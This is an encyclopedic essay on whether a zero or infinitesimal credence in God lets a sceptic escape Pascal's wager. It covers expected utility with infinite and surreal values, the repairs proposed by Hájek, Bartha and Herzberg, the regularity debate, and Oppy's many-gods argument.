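# Zero or infinitesimal credence as an escape from Pascal's wager

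## Pascal's argument and the probability it needs

Pascal's wager is an argument that a rational person should commit to belief in God because doing so is the best available bet. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) sketched it in the notes that became his *Pensées*. He argued that someone who cannot settle whether God exists still has to live either as a believer or not, and that even a slim chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything a believer could lose.

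One way to resist Pascal's argument is to deny that there is any chance God exists, or to say that the chance is smaller than Pascal allowed. Someone whose confidence in God is exactly zero has no prospect of reward to weigh, and someone whose confidence is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction may also escape the argument. A confidence of one in a trillion is not small enough to escape it.

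### Credence and expected utility

Decision theorists represent a person's confidence in a claim as a number from 0 to 1, called a *credence*, and how much the person values an outcome as another number, called a *utility*. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson's survey of work on the wager, begins with a small bet. The player wins $10 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $1 if it lands tails. Refusing the bet leaves the player's money unchanged. We assume that the player cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

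The *expected utility* of an option is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the option's value in each state times that state's probability. Taking the bet is therefore worth

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5

and refusing it is worth 0. Expected utility theory recommends the option with the higher total, so the player should take the bet.

If the coin is biased and lands heads with probability p, the bet is worth 10p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than 1/11. Raising the prize to $1,000 lowers this cut-off to 1/1,001, and raising it to a billion dollars lowers it to about one in a billion. But every finite prize leaves some cut-off, and a player whose credence in heads is below it should decline the bet. Pascal removed the cut-off by making the prize infinite.

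Pascal also had a version of the expected utility rule. He wrote that a fair gamble sets the uncertain gain against the certain stake "according to the proportion of the chances of gain and loss". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* express this algebraically. Suppose a gamble pays W with probability p and nothing otherwise, and let f be the fair stake. The player gives up f for certain and stands to gain W − f. Pascal's proportion is then f/(W − f) = p/(1 − p), which simplifies to f = pW, the expected utility of the gamble.

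### The wager in three premises

Pascal left the passage as a heavily corrected draft containing several arguments. The third is the one philosophers usually call "Pascal's wager". In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek reconstructs it from three premises.

The first premise is a table of values. Let p be the person's credence in God, U the value of wagering for God if God exists, and a, b and c the values of the other outcomes.

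| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | U = ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

a, b and c can be any finite values. "Wagering for God" stands for a whole way of life, which Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, describes as a set of practices that fosters belief and that the person keeps up until death. On his account, anyone who doesn't take up these practices is wagering against God. Some commentators would make b infinitely negative, since Pascal mentions hell. Hájek keeps it finite because Pascal also wrote that "justice to the outcast is less vast" than mercy towards the elect.

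The second premise is that rationality requires p to be positive. The third is that rationality requires choosing the option with the greatest expected utility, when there is one.

The symbol ∞ is not a real number (the real numbers are the ordinary numbers of the number line), so it needs its own arithmetic. Hájek adds it to the real numbers with two rules:

- ∞ + r = ∞, for every real number r
- ∞ × r = ∞, for every positive real number r

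The two expected utilities are then

- wagering for God: (∞ × p) + a(1 − p) = ∞
- wagering against God: bp + c(1 − p)

The second is a weighted average of b and c, so it lies between them and is finite, which means that wagering for God has the higher expected utility.

Pascal's calculation requires only that p be a positive real number. By the multiplication rule, half of ∞ is ∞, and so is a billionth of it. By the addition rule, the loss from a wasted religious life, a, makes no difference, however bad it is. By this argument, an agnostic with p = 1/2 and an atheist with p equal to one in a googolplex, or 1/10^(10^100), should both wager for God.

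That fact fails at p = 0. Oppy's *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018) includes the further rule that 0 × ∞ = 0, which makes the infinite term disappear. Hájek and Jackson illustrate the change by imagining a dial that sets the probability of salvation in a gamble whose only other outcome is nothing. The gamble is better than a sure dollar at one in a thousand, one in a trillion and every lower setting above zero, but at exactly zero the dollar is better. The continuity axiom of standard decision theory forbids such jumps, and some theorists reject infinite utilities for that reason. The jump also suggests that if there were probabilities above zero but below every ordinary setting of the dial, the preference might change somewhere among them.

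### Numbers smaller than every fraction

An *infinitesimal* is a positive number smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. No real number fits the description. One in a trillion is tiny, but it is larger than one in two trillion, and the same trick works for any other positive real number. So a probability that is positive and not infinitesimal, however small, counts here as an ordinary positive probability. (Hájek and Oppy call it "finite", which can mislead, since an infinitesimal is hardly infinite.)

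Some number systems do contain infinitesimals. The *hyperreal numbers*, which Abraham Robinson made rigorous in the 1960s, include the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. They follow the usual rules of arithmetic, and any two of them can be compared in size.

John Conway's *surreal numbers*, from 1976, also include infinite and infinitesimal numbers, but they are constructed differently. Conway builds them in stages. Each new number is a pair of sets of earlier numbers, a left set and a right set, and it lies between the two. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. If the left set contains 0 and the right set is empty, it is 1. After infinitely many stages, the left set can contain all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. With an empty right set, this gives ω (omega), which is greater than every whole number. If the left set contains 0 and the right set contains 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8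 and so on, the number is 1/ω, which is greater than zero and smaller than every positive real number.

Unlike ∞, ω changes under arithmetic. Adding 1 gives ω + 1, which is larger than ω, and halving gives ω/2, which is smaller but still infinite. Multiplying ω by 1/ω gives exactly 1.

Hájek wanted a number like this to solve a problem unrelated to sceptics. Suppose that someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. This is a *mixed strategy*, a choice left to a chance device. Its expected utility is half of ∞ plus something finite, which is still ∞, so it ties with wagering for God outright. Pascal's three premises therefore do not single out wagering for God as the best choice, and Hájek concludes that the argument is invalid as it stands. Setting U = ω breaks the tie, because half the chance of ω is worth less than the full chance.

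Replacing ∞ with ω keeps most of what Pascal wanted. At a credence of one in a million, the prospect of salvation contributes ω/1,000,000, which still exceeds every finite number. The size of p now affects how large the expected utility is, but for any ordinary positive p it does not affect which option has the higher expected utility. The drawback is theological. Pascal held that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", which is true of ∞, but ω + 1 is greater than ω, so a salvation worth ω is no longer the best thing conceivable.

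Using ω for infinite utility also raises a logical problem, because any system that contains ω contains 1/ω, and someone's credence in God might be 1/ω. Hájek accepts that anyone who allows infinite utility should allow infinitesimal probability too.

### What Pascal wrote about the chances

Hájek thinks Pascal anticipated the appeal to infinitesimal credence and deliberately ruled it out. In the decisive passage, Pascal describes the real situation as "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". He then states a general rule that where the prize is infinite, one must give everything, provided that "there is not an infinity of chances of loss against that of gain". If there is one chance of winning and n equally likely chances of losing, the probability of winning is p = 1/(n + 1). This is an ordinary positive probability if n is finite, and could be infinitesimal only if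 n were infinite. Hájek therefore credits Pascal with a rough idea of infinitesimal probability centuries before anyone made it precise.

But in the sentence just before, Pascal imagines "an infinity of chances, of which one only would be for you", and says that it would still be right to wager. The sentence is confusing because he first talks about staking one life to win two or three, which would be a dreadful bet at those odds, and only at the end mentions the prize of "an infinity of an infinitely happy life". Taken at face value, though, it implies that the reader should bet even when p is infinitesimal, which is the case that the next sentence sets aside.

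The two sentences do not quite contradict each other. The first is a hypothetical ("if there were"), and the second turns to the actual case with "But there is here". Pascal may have meant that the bet would be right even at infinite odds against winning, and that the real odds are better. The hypothetical claim still needs a defence, and Hájek calls it "far from obvious". He comes closest to vindicating it by giving up single-number utilities and ranking options first by their chance of heaven, using earthly goods only to break ties. Under that ranking, even an infinitesimal chance of heaven settles the choice, but the ranking relies on a different theory of value from the one in the table.

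Thirouin (1994), in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal*, warns against rewriting the passage as equations, because Pascal had no explicit notion of probability as a ratio of favourable cases to possible ones. Pascal reasoned with the *parti*, the fair division of the stakes when gamblers break off a game early, a problem he had discussed in letters with Pierre de Fermat in 1654. The baffling English phrase "It is all divided" translates *cela ôte tout parti*. Thirouin takes this to mean that no fair division exists, because no sum in hand would compensate the player for giving up the infinite prize. He also takes Pascal to be granting the unbeliever the worst plausible odds, a single chance against a large but finite number, so that the conclusion will hold all the more strongly at better odds.

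This supports Hájek on the main point, that the argument as Pascal meant it assumes finite odds. It gives less support to the idea that Pascal had a theory of infinitesimal probability. In *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, Wenmackers (2018) holds that Pascal anticipated such probabilities and rejected them, but finds his reasons unclear. The passage offers hardly any. Not long after writing that "Reason can decide nothing here", Pascal asserts that the chances of loss are finite in number. A few lines later he returns to "equal risks of gain and of loss", as if p were 1/2.

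### Rescher's atheist and Oppy's sceptic

Infinitesimal probabilities entered the modern debate through a dispute over whom the wager is meant to persuade. Nicholas Rescher defended the argument in his 1985 book *Pascal's Wager*, but he did not think it had to persuade everyone. Pascal was writing for the worldly, self-interested doubter, and Rescher exempted several other kinds of people, including pure hedonists who care nothing for future benefits and disbelievers who expect God to forgive everyone anyway. His first exemption was for the convinced atheist, who sets p at zero. Rescher held that the exact size of p is irrelevant for anyone else.

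Graham Oppy, in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, found a mathematical slip in this. Rescher moves freely between saying that the probability must be "non-zero" and saying that it must be "finite", as though these came to the same thing. They do not, because an infinitesimal probability is neither zero nor finite in the relevant sense. Once p may be infinitesimal, Oppy argued, the expected utility of betting on God could be any amount above a(1 − p), depending on which infinite value and which infinitesimal go into the product. The conclusion no longer follows automatically from p > 0. Readers who find infinitesimals suspect can have the point in another form: in the standard mathematics of infinitely many possibilities, a set of possible worlds can have probability zero without being empty. (Library records date Oppy's paper to 1991, in volume 30 of the *International Journal for Philosophy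 of Religion*. Hájek cites it as 1990, the year also given on the Infidels website's copy.)

Rescher could also exempt cautious sceptics who decline to give God an ordinary positive probability. Oppy thought this reply conceded too much, because the cautious sceptic looks very like the reader Pascal was addressing. Oppy argued that someone who agrees that reason cannot decide about God has no good grounds for favouring the Christian God over endless possible rivals, and so no good grounds for giving that God more than an infinitesimal credence.

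Harmon Holcomb objected that this judges the wager by purely theoretical probabilities, when Pascal was advising particular people on a practical decision. Oppy replied in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* that his case did not rest on a logician's abstraction. He wrote that actual atheists and agnostics typically think they have hardly any more reason to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternative deities.

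## How a zero or infinitesimal probability changes the calculation

### Probability zero

An atheist who sets p at exactly 0 has the simplest calculation. The rule that 0 × ∞ = 0 removes the infinite reward from the sum, and b drops out as well, since it also belongs to the state in which God exists. That leaves

- wagering for God: (∞ × 0) + (a × 1) = a
- wagering against God: (b × 0) + (c × 1) = c

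The atheist should therefore wager for God only if a religious life in a godless world is at least as good as an irreligious one. Pascal's three premises allow the values of these two lives, a and c, to be any finite numbers, so they don't settle whether that condition holds.

The result depends on the convention that 0 × ∞ = 0, without which the atheist's sum would be undefined. The convention is reasonable because an outcome with no chance of happening should not affect what an option is worth.

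Pascal thought that a was no worse than c, telling the doubter, "If you lose, you lose nothing." If he was right, even a credence of zero gives no reason to wager against God. The philosopher Paul Bartha writes in *The Philosophers' Magazine* that William James and Jeff Jordan also stress the earthly benefits of belief. The evidence is mixed, and Bartha cites Paul Saka's observation that some studies link religious belief to higher well-being in individuals but lower well-being in societies. A sceptic has a reason to decline the wager only if c is greater than a and p is low enough.

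### Infinitesimal probability and the plain symbol ∞

Someone with an infinitesimal credence still has a chance of the infinite reward, so the infinite term stays in the sum and needs a value. Oppy argues in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* that it has none. He treats an infinitesimal as the counterpart of ∞, in that removing part of it can't make it smaller, just as adding to ∞ can't make it larger. If the infinitesimal is 1/∞, then multiplying it by ∞ is the same as dividing ∞ by itself, which has no single answer. The whole numbers, for example, can be split into infinitely many pairs, infinitely many triples, or infinitely many infinite sets, so the answer could be 2, 3 or ∞.

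Assigning a value to ∞ × 1/∞ leads to a contradiction. Suppose the product is 1. Doubling it should give 2, but 2 × ∞ = ∞, so (2 × ∞) × 1/∞ is still 1.

Because the product is undefined, wagering for God has no expected utility, so maximizing expected utility can't settle which way to wager. This blocks Pascal's conclusion, but a sceptic with an infinitesimal p and a reward of ∞ only lacks a reason to wager for God, whereas an atheist with p = 0 and c greater than a has a reason to wager against God.

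### Coin tosses and the case for ω

Defenders of the wager have a separate reason to give up ∞, because deciding by coin toss whether to wager then has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright. Antony Duff published the essentials of this objection in 1986, and Hájek took it further. A die, a lottery ticket, or the chance of seeing a meteor quantum-tunnel through a mountain could replace the coin. The person need not intend to gamble, since someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer, and so does a devil worshipper. If those chances are ordinary positive ones, every action has infinite expected utility, and decision theory can't rank any action above another.

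George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between infinite expected utilities by choosing the option with the highest probability of the prize. Hájek finds this tie-breaker plausible but points out that Pascal's argument does not include it. Roy Sorensen objected that it is ad hoc.

Replacing ∞ with ω makes the tie-breaker unnecessary. But it was unclear whether a rational person should maximize expected utility when utilities are infinite. The usual justification for maximizing it is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, real-number utilities can represent them, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Edward McClennen objected that an infinite reward violates the continuity axiom, which requires that if someone prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, some gamble between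 salvation and nothing is exactly as good as the dollar. When salvation is worth ∞, no such gamble exists.

Herzberg's *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (2011) answered McClennen by proving a version of the theorem for hyperreal utilities. Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* (2020) proved one for surreal utilities. Both versions loosen continuity by allowing gambles with infinitesimal probabilities. For example, if salvation is worth ω and a dollar is worth 1, a gamble with a 1/ω chance of salvation is worth exactly as much as the dollar.

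This repair also helps the sceptic. The theorems need infinitesimal chances that can give an infinite reward a finite expected value, and a sceptic's credence in God might be one of those chances. Herzberg requires the wagerer to be able to compare gambles with infinitesimal chances, but he assumes that the wagerer's credence in God is an ordinary positive probability. Someone who rejects that assumption can still use his arithmetic.

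### The condition for wagering

Hyperreal and surreal numbers obey the usual rules of algebra, so we can work out exactly when wagering for God is the better option. It is better when

pU + (1 − p)a > pb + (1 − p)c

Moving the terms with p to the left and those with 1 − p to the right gives

p(U − b) > (1 − p)(c − a)

The left side is the gain from having wagered for God if God exists, times the probability that God exists. The right side is the loss from having wagered for God if there is no God, times the probability of that. The two sides are equal when

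p = (c − a) / ((U − b) + (c − a))

For the coin bet that wins $10 or loses $1, this formula gives a cut-off of 1/11. When U = ω and c is greater than a, there is still a cut-off, but it is infinitesimal.

If a and b are 0 and c is 5, wagering for God is worth pU and wagering against God is worth 5(1 − p), which is just under 5 for all the credences below.

| Value of salvation, U | Credence, p | Value of wagering for God, pU | Better option |
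|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | ω/10¹⁰⁰, which is infinite | Wager for God |
| ω | 1/√ω | √ω, which is infinite | Wager for God |
| ω | 1/ω | 1 | Wager against God |
| ω | 1/ω² | 1/ω, which is infinitesimal | Wager against God |
| 10ω | 1/ω | 10 | Wager for God |

The first row shows why an ordinary tiny credence does not avoid the wager. In the second row p is infinitesimal, yet wagering for God is still the better choice. The number √ω is infinite but infinitely smaller than ω, so its reciprocal is infinitely larger than 1/ω. Hájek uses this case to show that the repaired wager still applies to some people with infinitesimal credences. In the third row the infinite utility multiplied by the infinitesimal credence is finite. With U = ω, the cut-off is 5/(ω + 5), slightly below 5/ω.

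The last row has the same credence as the third but a larger reward, which changes the verdict. Wenmackers concludes that an infinitesimal probability can neutralize an infinite utility if it is small enough relative to that utility. The relative sizes of the probability and the reward also matter when the reward is finite. She argues that any decision theory for such cases should let infinite utilities and infinitesimal probabilities combine, a requirement she calls "harmony". Oppy's arithmetic does not meet this requirement because it leaves their product undefined.

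An infinitesimal credence gives the sceptic a reason to decline the wager only if it is small enough relative to the value of salvation. For any infinitesimal credence there is a reward large enough to outweigh it, but any infinite reward can be cancelled by a small enough credence. Herzberg remarks that in Pascal's setting God decides how much salvation is worth, and that a believer can learn from scripture only that its value is infinite. So neither side can show that the product of credence and reward falls on the side of the cut-off that they need.

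Changing the scale does not help. Utilities have no natural unit, so U, a, b and c can all be multiplied by ten without changing any verdict. Multiplying only U by ten changes what the person wants, because it makes salvation worth ten times as much relative to earthly goods.

Chen and Rubio describe a man, Blaise, whose preferences would show that his credence is small enough to cancel the infinite value of salvation. Blaise has a free ticket for salvation and would not sell it for any amount of money. He then receives a lot of evidence that the ticket is fake. Now he would sell it at some price but would not give it away. If he still values salvation infinitely, his credence that the ticket is genuine must have become infinitesimal.

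Chen and Rubio also consider a case in which Zeus rewards his followers infinitely, while Apollo rewards atheists with an infinity of a much higher order. If the credence is 0.5 in Zeus and 0.1 in Apollo, atheism is the best choice because Apollo's reward is so much larger. If the credence in Apollo is instead the reciprocal of his reward, that reward adds exactly 1 to the expected utility of atheism, and following Zeus is best. They conclude that the wager can't provide a reason for religion independent of the evidence, since the right choice depends on the person's credences.

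The condition also settles what to do about coin tosses. Let q be the chance that a mixed strategy leads to wagering for God. Herzberg's expression for the advantage of wagering outright over the mixed strategy can be rewritten as

(1 − q) × [p(U − b) − (1 − p)(c − a)]

The expression in square brackets is positive exactly when the condition for wagering holds. In the example, it is negative for someone with p = 1/ω, so tossing a coin is better than wagering for God outright, and wagering against God is better still.

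### Versions in which any chance is enough

If infinitesimal chances cancel infinite rewards, earthly goods must have an exchange rate with infinitesimal chances of heaven. Suppose two religions each promise a salvation worth ω, and someone's credence in the first is higher by 1/ω. The first is then worth one unit more, so a bribe worth two units should persuade the person to switch to the second. Chen and Rubio acknowledge as a limitation that their theory can't represent someone who would refuse every earthly bribe for even an infinitesimally better chance of heaven.

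Hájek reformulates the wager in four ways. The first uses surreal numbers, and the second ranks options by their chance of heaven, using earthly goods only to break ties. In the second, every outcome has an earthly value and a heavenly value, and the heavenly value is 1 for salvation and 0 for everything else. If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has a heavenly expectation of p and wagering against God has 0. Even an infinitesimal p, such as 1/ω², is greater than 0, so someone with this ranking should wager for God. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has a heavenly expectation of p/2, which is worse than wagering for God outright. The options tie only if p is exactly zero, in which case the earthly values a and c decide.

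His third version treats salvation as a finite pleasure that lasts forever and compares long-run averages. If salvation provides one unit of utility per year without end, its long-run average is 1. An earthly life worth 5 units in total, with nothing afterwards, averages 5/t after t years, which approaches 0 as t grows. Salvation therefore counts as 1 and every earthly outcome as 0, so wagering for God is worth p and wagering against God is worth 0. Again, any positive p is enough to favor wagering for God. At p = 0 the two options tie even when c is greater than a, because averaging removes the difference between earthly lives.

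The long-run version still favors wagering at an infinitesimal credence only because it sets earthly values at exactly zero. Hájek notes that infinitesimal values could replace the zeros without harming the argument, provided that p is not infinitesimal. If p is infinitesimal, they can change the result. Suppose the earthly life counts as 5/ω instead of 0. A person with p = 1/ω would then compare 1/ω for wagering with almost 5/ω for not wagering, and should not wager.

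The fourth version gives salvation a finite but enormous utility, U. Hájek considers everyone who ever assigns an ordinary positive probability to God's existence, and makes U large enough to persuade the most sceptical of them. If the lowest such credence is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the earthly values are those in the table, U must exceed 5 × (10¹⁰⁰ − 1). A person with an infinitesimal credence escapes this version completely, because an infinitesimal fraction of any finite reward is infinitesimal.

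*Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) instead measures the utility of each outcome relative to another outcome, with a third outcome, no better than either, as the zero point. Salvation has infinite utility relative to an earthly good if the person would give up that good for a gamble between salvation and the zero point, however small the chance of salvation. Relative to salvation, salvation has a utility of 1 and every earthly outcome has a utility of 0. If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God then has an expected utility of p, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has p/2, and not wagering has 0. This gives Schlesinger's tie-breaker the theoretical support it lacked.

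Wagering still wins in Bartha's table if p is infinitesimal, because p is greater than 0. But the zeros in the table depend on Bartha's assumption that all probabilities are real numbers, which he makes for simplicity and to stay close to Pascal. The person who values salvation at ω and an irreligious life at 5 meets Bartha's definition because they would give up the 5 for any real-numbered chance of salvation, but they would not give it up for a chance of 1/ω. If the definition also covered infinitesimal chances, the irreligious life would score 5/ω instead of 0, and cancellation would be possible again.

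Bartha's repair therefore leaves the sceptic's case unaddressed. Oppy objects in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* that anyone who accepts infinite utilities has no good reason to exclude infinitesimal credences. Bartha admits that the argument does not work for people who lack Pascal's preferences, and a person who would give up an infinitesimal chance of heaven for an earthly good may lack them.

### Can salvation still be the best possible thing?

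Hájek's thesis in his 2003 paper is that mixed strategies make Pascal's argument invalid. His case does not rest on infinitesimals. He raises the possibility that a probability of 1/ω could cancel a utility of ω as a qualification to one of his four repairs of the argument. His objection to all four repairs concerns the value of salvation.

Hájek poses a dilemma. If salvation is worth ∞, nothing could be better, but tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering. If it is worth ω, the coin toss is worse, but salvation is no longer the best thing conceivable, because a reward of ω² would be infinitely better. The other repairs have the same problem. A long-run average of 1 could have been 2, a finite reward could have been larger, and God could have added a third kind of value that outranks the heavenly kind. Pascal needs a reward that nothing can improve but whose expected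 value falls as its probability falls, and Hájek saw no prospect of finding one.

Chen and Rubio reply that Hájek takes the numbers too literally. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and salvation ω. We could represent the same preferences by giving the apple ω and salvation ω². The fact that some numbers are larger than the one assigned to salvation doesn't show that anything is better than salvation. This answers the charge that ω makes salvation second-rate well, but it doesn't fit Pascal's remark that adding one to infinity changes nothing. The notes to Hájek's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mention his later version of the wager, which keeps ∞ for salvation, sets damnation at −∞, and appears to be valid. On Oppy's arithmetic, an infinitesimal credence would make that calculation undefined too.

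Herzberg answers Hájek's dilemma by constructing the kind of value that Hájek thought impossible. He adds to the real numbers a greatest value I, along with a smaller value qI for each probability q between 0 and 1. Every qI is still greater than every finite number. Adding any finite amount to I leaves it unchanged, but half of I is less than I. Herzberg notes that q may also be infinitesimal. By his ordering, a chance of I would then outrank every earthly good even for someone whose credence in it is infinitesimal.

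A drawback of this construction is that earthly gains and losses don't affect the value of any option that includes a chance of salvation. Herzberg's proof that such values can represent rational preferences also assumes a person who is indifferent among all outcomes except salvation. That person loses nothing by living religiously in a godless world, so c − a is zero, and any positive credence would favour wagering even with U = ω.

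## Whether such a credence in God can be rational

### The case for zero

Some atheists think they can prove that there is no God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions the argument that nothing could be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, because the idea is contradictory. If that argument is sound, God is as impossible as a square circle, and zero is the right credence.

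Atheists without a proof can appeal to a more permissive standard of rationality. Some Bayesians, who model rational belief with probability theory, hold that credences need only be *coherent* to be rational, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. An atheist who gives God's existence a credence of 0 and God's non-existence a credence of 1 obeys those rules. But so does someone who is certain that Odin exists, so coherence is a weak defence of any particular credence.

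Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, argues for some zero credences to defend Pascal. Jordan thinks a woman called Jones should be certain that she had parents, even though it is logically possible that she had none. Jordan treats "cooked-up" theologies in the same way. If nothing beyond logical possibility supports a god who damns believers and rewards atheists, we can set that god's probability to zero, and it no longer threatens the wager. An atheist could say the same about Pascal's God, so Jordan's defence works only if there is some credible evidence for Christianity.

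### Regularity and the charge of dogmatism

*Regularity* is the proposed rule that a rational person gives probability zero only to what is impossible. Wenmackers recounts in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* that Abner Shimony proposed a version of it in 1955 as a stricter form of coherence. The usual argument for it concerns bets. Suppose that an atheist whose credence in God is p = 0 takes a bet that loses $100 if there is a God and wins nothing if there isn't. The expected loss is 0 × $100 = $0, so the bet is fair by the atheist's own credences, even though the atheist can lose money on it and cannot win any.

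The atheist can reply that the loss comes only in a case that has no chance of happening. The atheist is also free to decline the bet, since their credences make it merely acceptable. Jordan considers exposure to such bets a tolerable drawback, because only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it.

A more serious complaint is that a credence of zero cannot respond to evidence. Bayesians update by *conditionalization*. On learning some evidence E, a person's new credence in God (G) should equal their old credence in God given E:

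P(G | E) = P(G and E) / P(E)

If P(G) is 0, Bayes' theorem keeps it at 0 after any evidence with a positive probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the rule against such credences "Cromwell's rule", after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged his readers to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley advised leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would leave you unmoved.

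Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, applies the point to religion. Duncan is not a believer, but he says he could change his mind if many witnesses with cameras were present when a booming voice came from above and a sea then parted. He also asks whether it could ever be rational to refuse to spend a penny on a bet that pays $100 million if God exists. He is arguing against people whose credence in God covers a range that includes zero, but people whose credence is exactly zero have the same problem.

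Regularity does permit a credence of zero in impossibilities, and many philosophers think that God's existence is either necessary or impossible. An atheist who thinks it is impossible might therefore claim to satisfy the rule. Hájek and Jackson answer with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but a person with neither a proof nor a counterexample should not give it a credence of 0 or 1. They contrast it with trivial falsehoods such as 0 = 1, where certainty is reasonable. The arguments that God is contradictory are much more disputed than the falsity of 0 = 1, so they might justify a very low credence without justifying zero.

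### Possible events with probability zero

Standard probability theory violates regularity because it assigns probability 0 to some events that could happen. A radium atom, for example, could decay at any instant, including exactly noon. The probability that it decays within a short interval around noon shrinks towards zero as the interval gets shorter. The probability that it decays at exactly noon can be no greater than any of these, so if it is a real number, it is 0.

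This happens whenever there are too many possibilities to put on a numbered list. At most ten mutually exclusive events can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. By going through these groups in order, we can list every event with an ordinary positive probability. The instants in an hour cannot all fit on such a list, so nearly all of them must have probability zero, unless we allow infinitesimals.

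An atheist can therefore hold that God is possible and still set p at 0. Hájek and Jackson point out that this atheist should still consider another of Pascal's arguments, which does not use probabilities. If wagering for God leaves the atheist no worse off when God does not exist, then wagering is better if God exists and never worse. They add that a credence of zero may be dogmatic. For the atom, we have a physical theory that spreads the chance of decay smoothly over time, and noon is a single point in that time. The atheist needs a comparable reason for treating God's existence as one point among uncountably many.

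Critics of regularity also have to explain how we can be more confident in a decay at noon than in a contradiction if both have probability zero. Kenny Easwaran's *Regularity and hyperreal credences* (2014) answers that the full structure of a probability function, not just the number it gives each event, can represent the difference. One proposal compares events by their conditional probabilities and by which events include which others. Thong's *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (2023) agrees that such proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but gives a counterexample to them as general rules for comparing confidence.

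Regularity supports Pascal's premise that p is positive, but his defenders have reason to be wary of it. It requires a positive credence that even a lifetime spent avoiding religion will end in wagering for God, and this strengthens the mixed-strategy objection if the credence is not infinitesimal. It also requires a positive credence in every possible rival god, which is why Jordan rejects it.

Some people have no exact credence in God, only a range, such as everything from 0 to 1/100. Hájek argued in 2000 that the wager fails if rationality permits a range that includes 0. Wagering for God has the higher expected utility at every ordinary positive value in the range, but not at 0 if c is greater than a, so the range doesn't settle whether to wager. Duncan replies that such a range is dogmatic, because conditionalization can never raise its lower end above 0. He adds that someone who wants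 to minimize the worst possible regret should wager anyway, since refusing might mean forgoing an infinite expected utility. Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, accepts that the wager fails for a range that includes 0, but argues that no rational person has such a range for a contingent claim, one that could be true or false. She counts God's existence as contingent, which Hájek and Jackson call a minority view. They note that the range could instead start at an infinitesimal, but then the problems with infinitesimal credence apply again.

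### The argument from infinitely many gods

An infinitesimal credence is positive, so it satisfies regularity. It also needs some support from the evidence, and Oppy tries to provide this in his reply to Rescher. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. There are infinitely many possible gods, at most one of whom exists.
2. Reason gives no grounds for thinking any of them more likely than another.
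3. A person with no such grounds should give them all the same credence.
4. Infinitely many equal credences cannot be ordinary ones, because their total would exceed 1. If each were 1/1,000, for example, the first 1,001 would already be too many.

It follows that the credence in Pascal's God is at most infinitesimal.

Oppy makes the list of gods infinite by imagining, for each whole number n, a god who rewards all and only those who live for exactly n years, and another who rewards all and only the first n people to die. He admits that these gods are whimsical. He takes the second step from Pascal's own remark that reason can decide nothing about God.

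The step to equal credences is the weakest. Infinitely many gods need not get equal credences. As Oppy points out in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, we could give the first god 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. These credences add up to 1, and none of them is zero or infinitesimal. Oppy also doubts that a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number is possible, because in his arithmetic no number multiplied by ∞ gives 1. Wenmackers describes a theory that allows such a lottery by giving each ticket an infinitesimal probability and changing the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities.

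Oppy's later version relies on a larger infinity of gods. James Cargile had suggested a different god for every real number x, one who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. There are too many real numbers to fit on even an infinite numbered list, so most of these gods must be given zero or infinitesimal credence. But the argument doesn't determine which gods get larger credences, and Pascal's God could be one of them. To rule that out, Oppy still has to show that reason doesn't favour Pascal's God over the rest.

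Even if reason favours none of the gods, how we treat them equally depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a lottery ticket, which either wins or doesn't, though nobody should conclude that its probability of winning is 1/2. If we divide the possibilities by individual god, Pascal's God gets an infinitesimal probability. If we first divide them into gods who reward faith, gods who reward long lives and gods who care about numbers, each group gets a probability of 1/3, and Pascal's God may share the first group's with only a few others.

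Some philosophers reject the second step and argue that Pascal's God is more likely than the invented ones. William Lycan and George Schlesinger compare gods to scientific theories. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. An "absolutely perfect" being is a simple hypothesis, they argue, because its other attributes follow from its perfection. If a god rewards people for dying at 43, we have to explain why he chose that age, and any explanation makes the hypothesis more complicated. Jordan has suggested elsewhere that we can dismiss outlandish gods because no tradition supports them.

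Neither reply fully defends the wager. A perfect being might not reward belief at all. One of Oppy's examples is a god who favours atheists and agnostics because they have proportioned their belief to the evidence. Tradition supports Islam and many other religions as well as Catholicism. But there are only finitely many established traditions, so a person who takes tradition seriously can give each an ordinary credence, and p is then no longer infinitesimal. The objection that other gods also offer infinite rewards remains.

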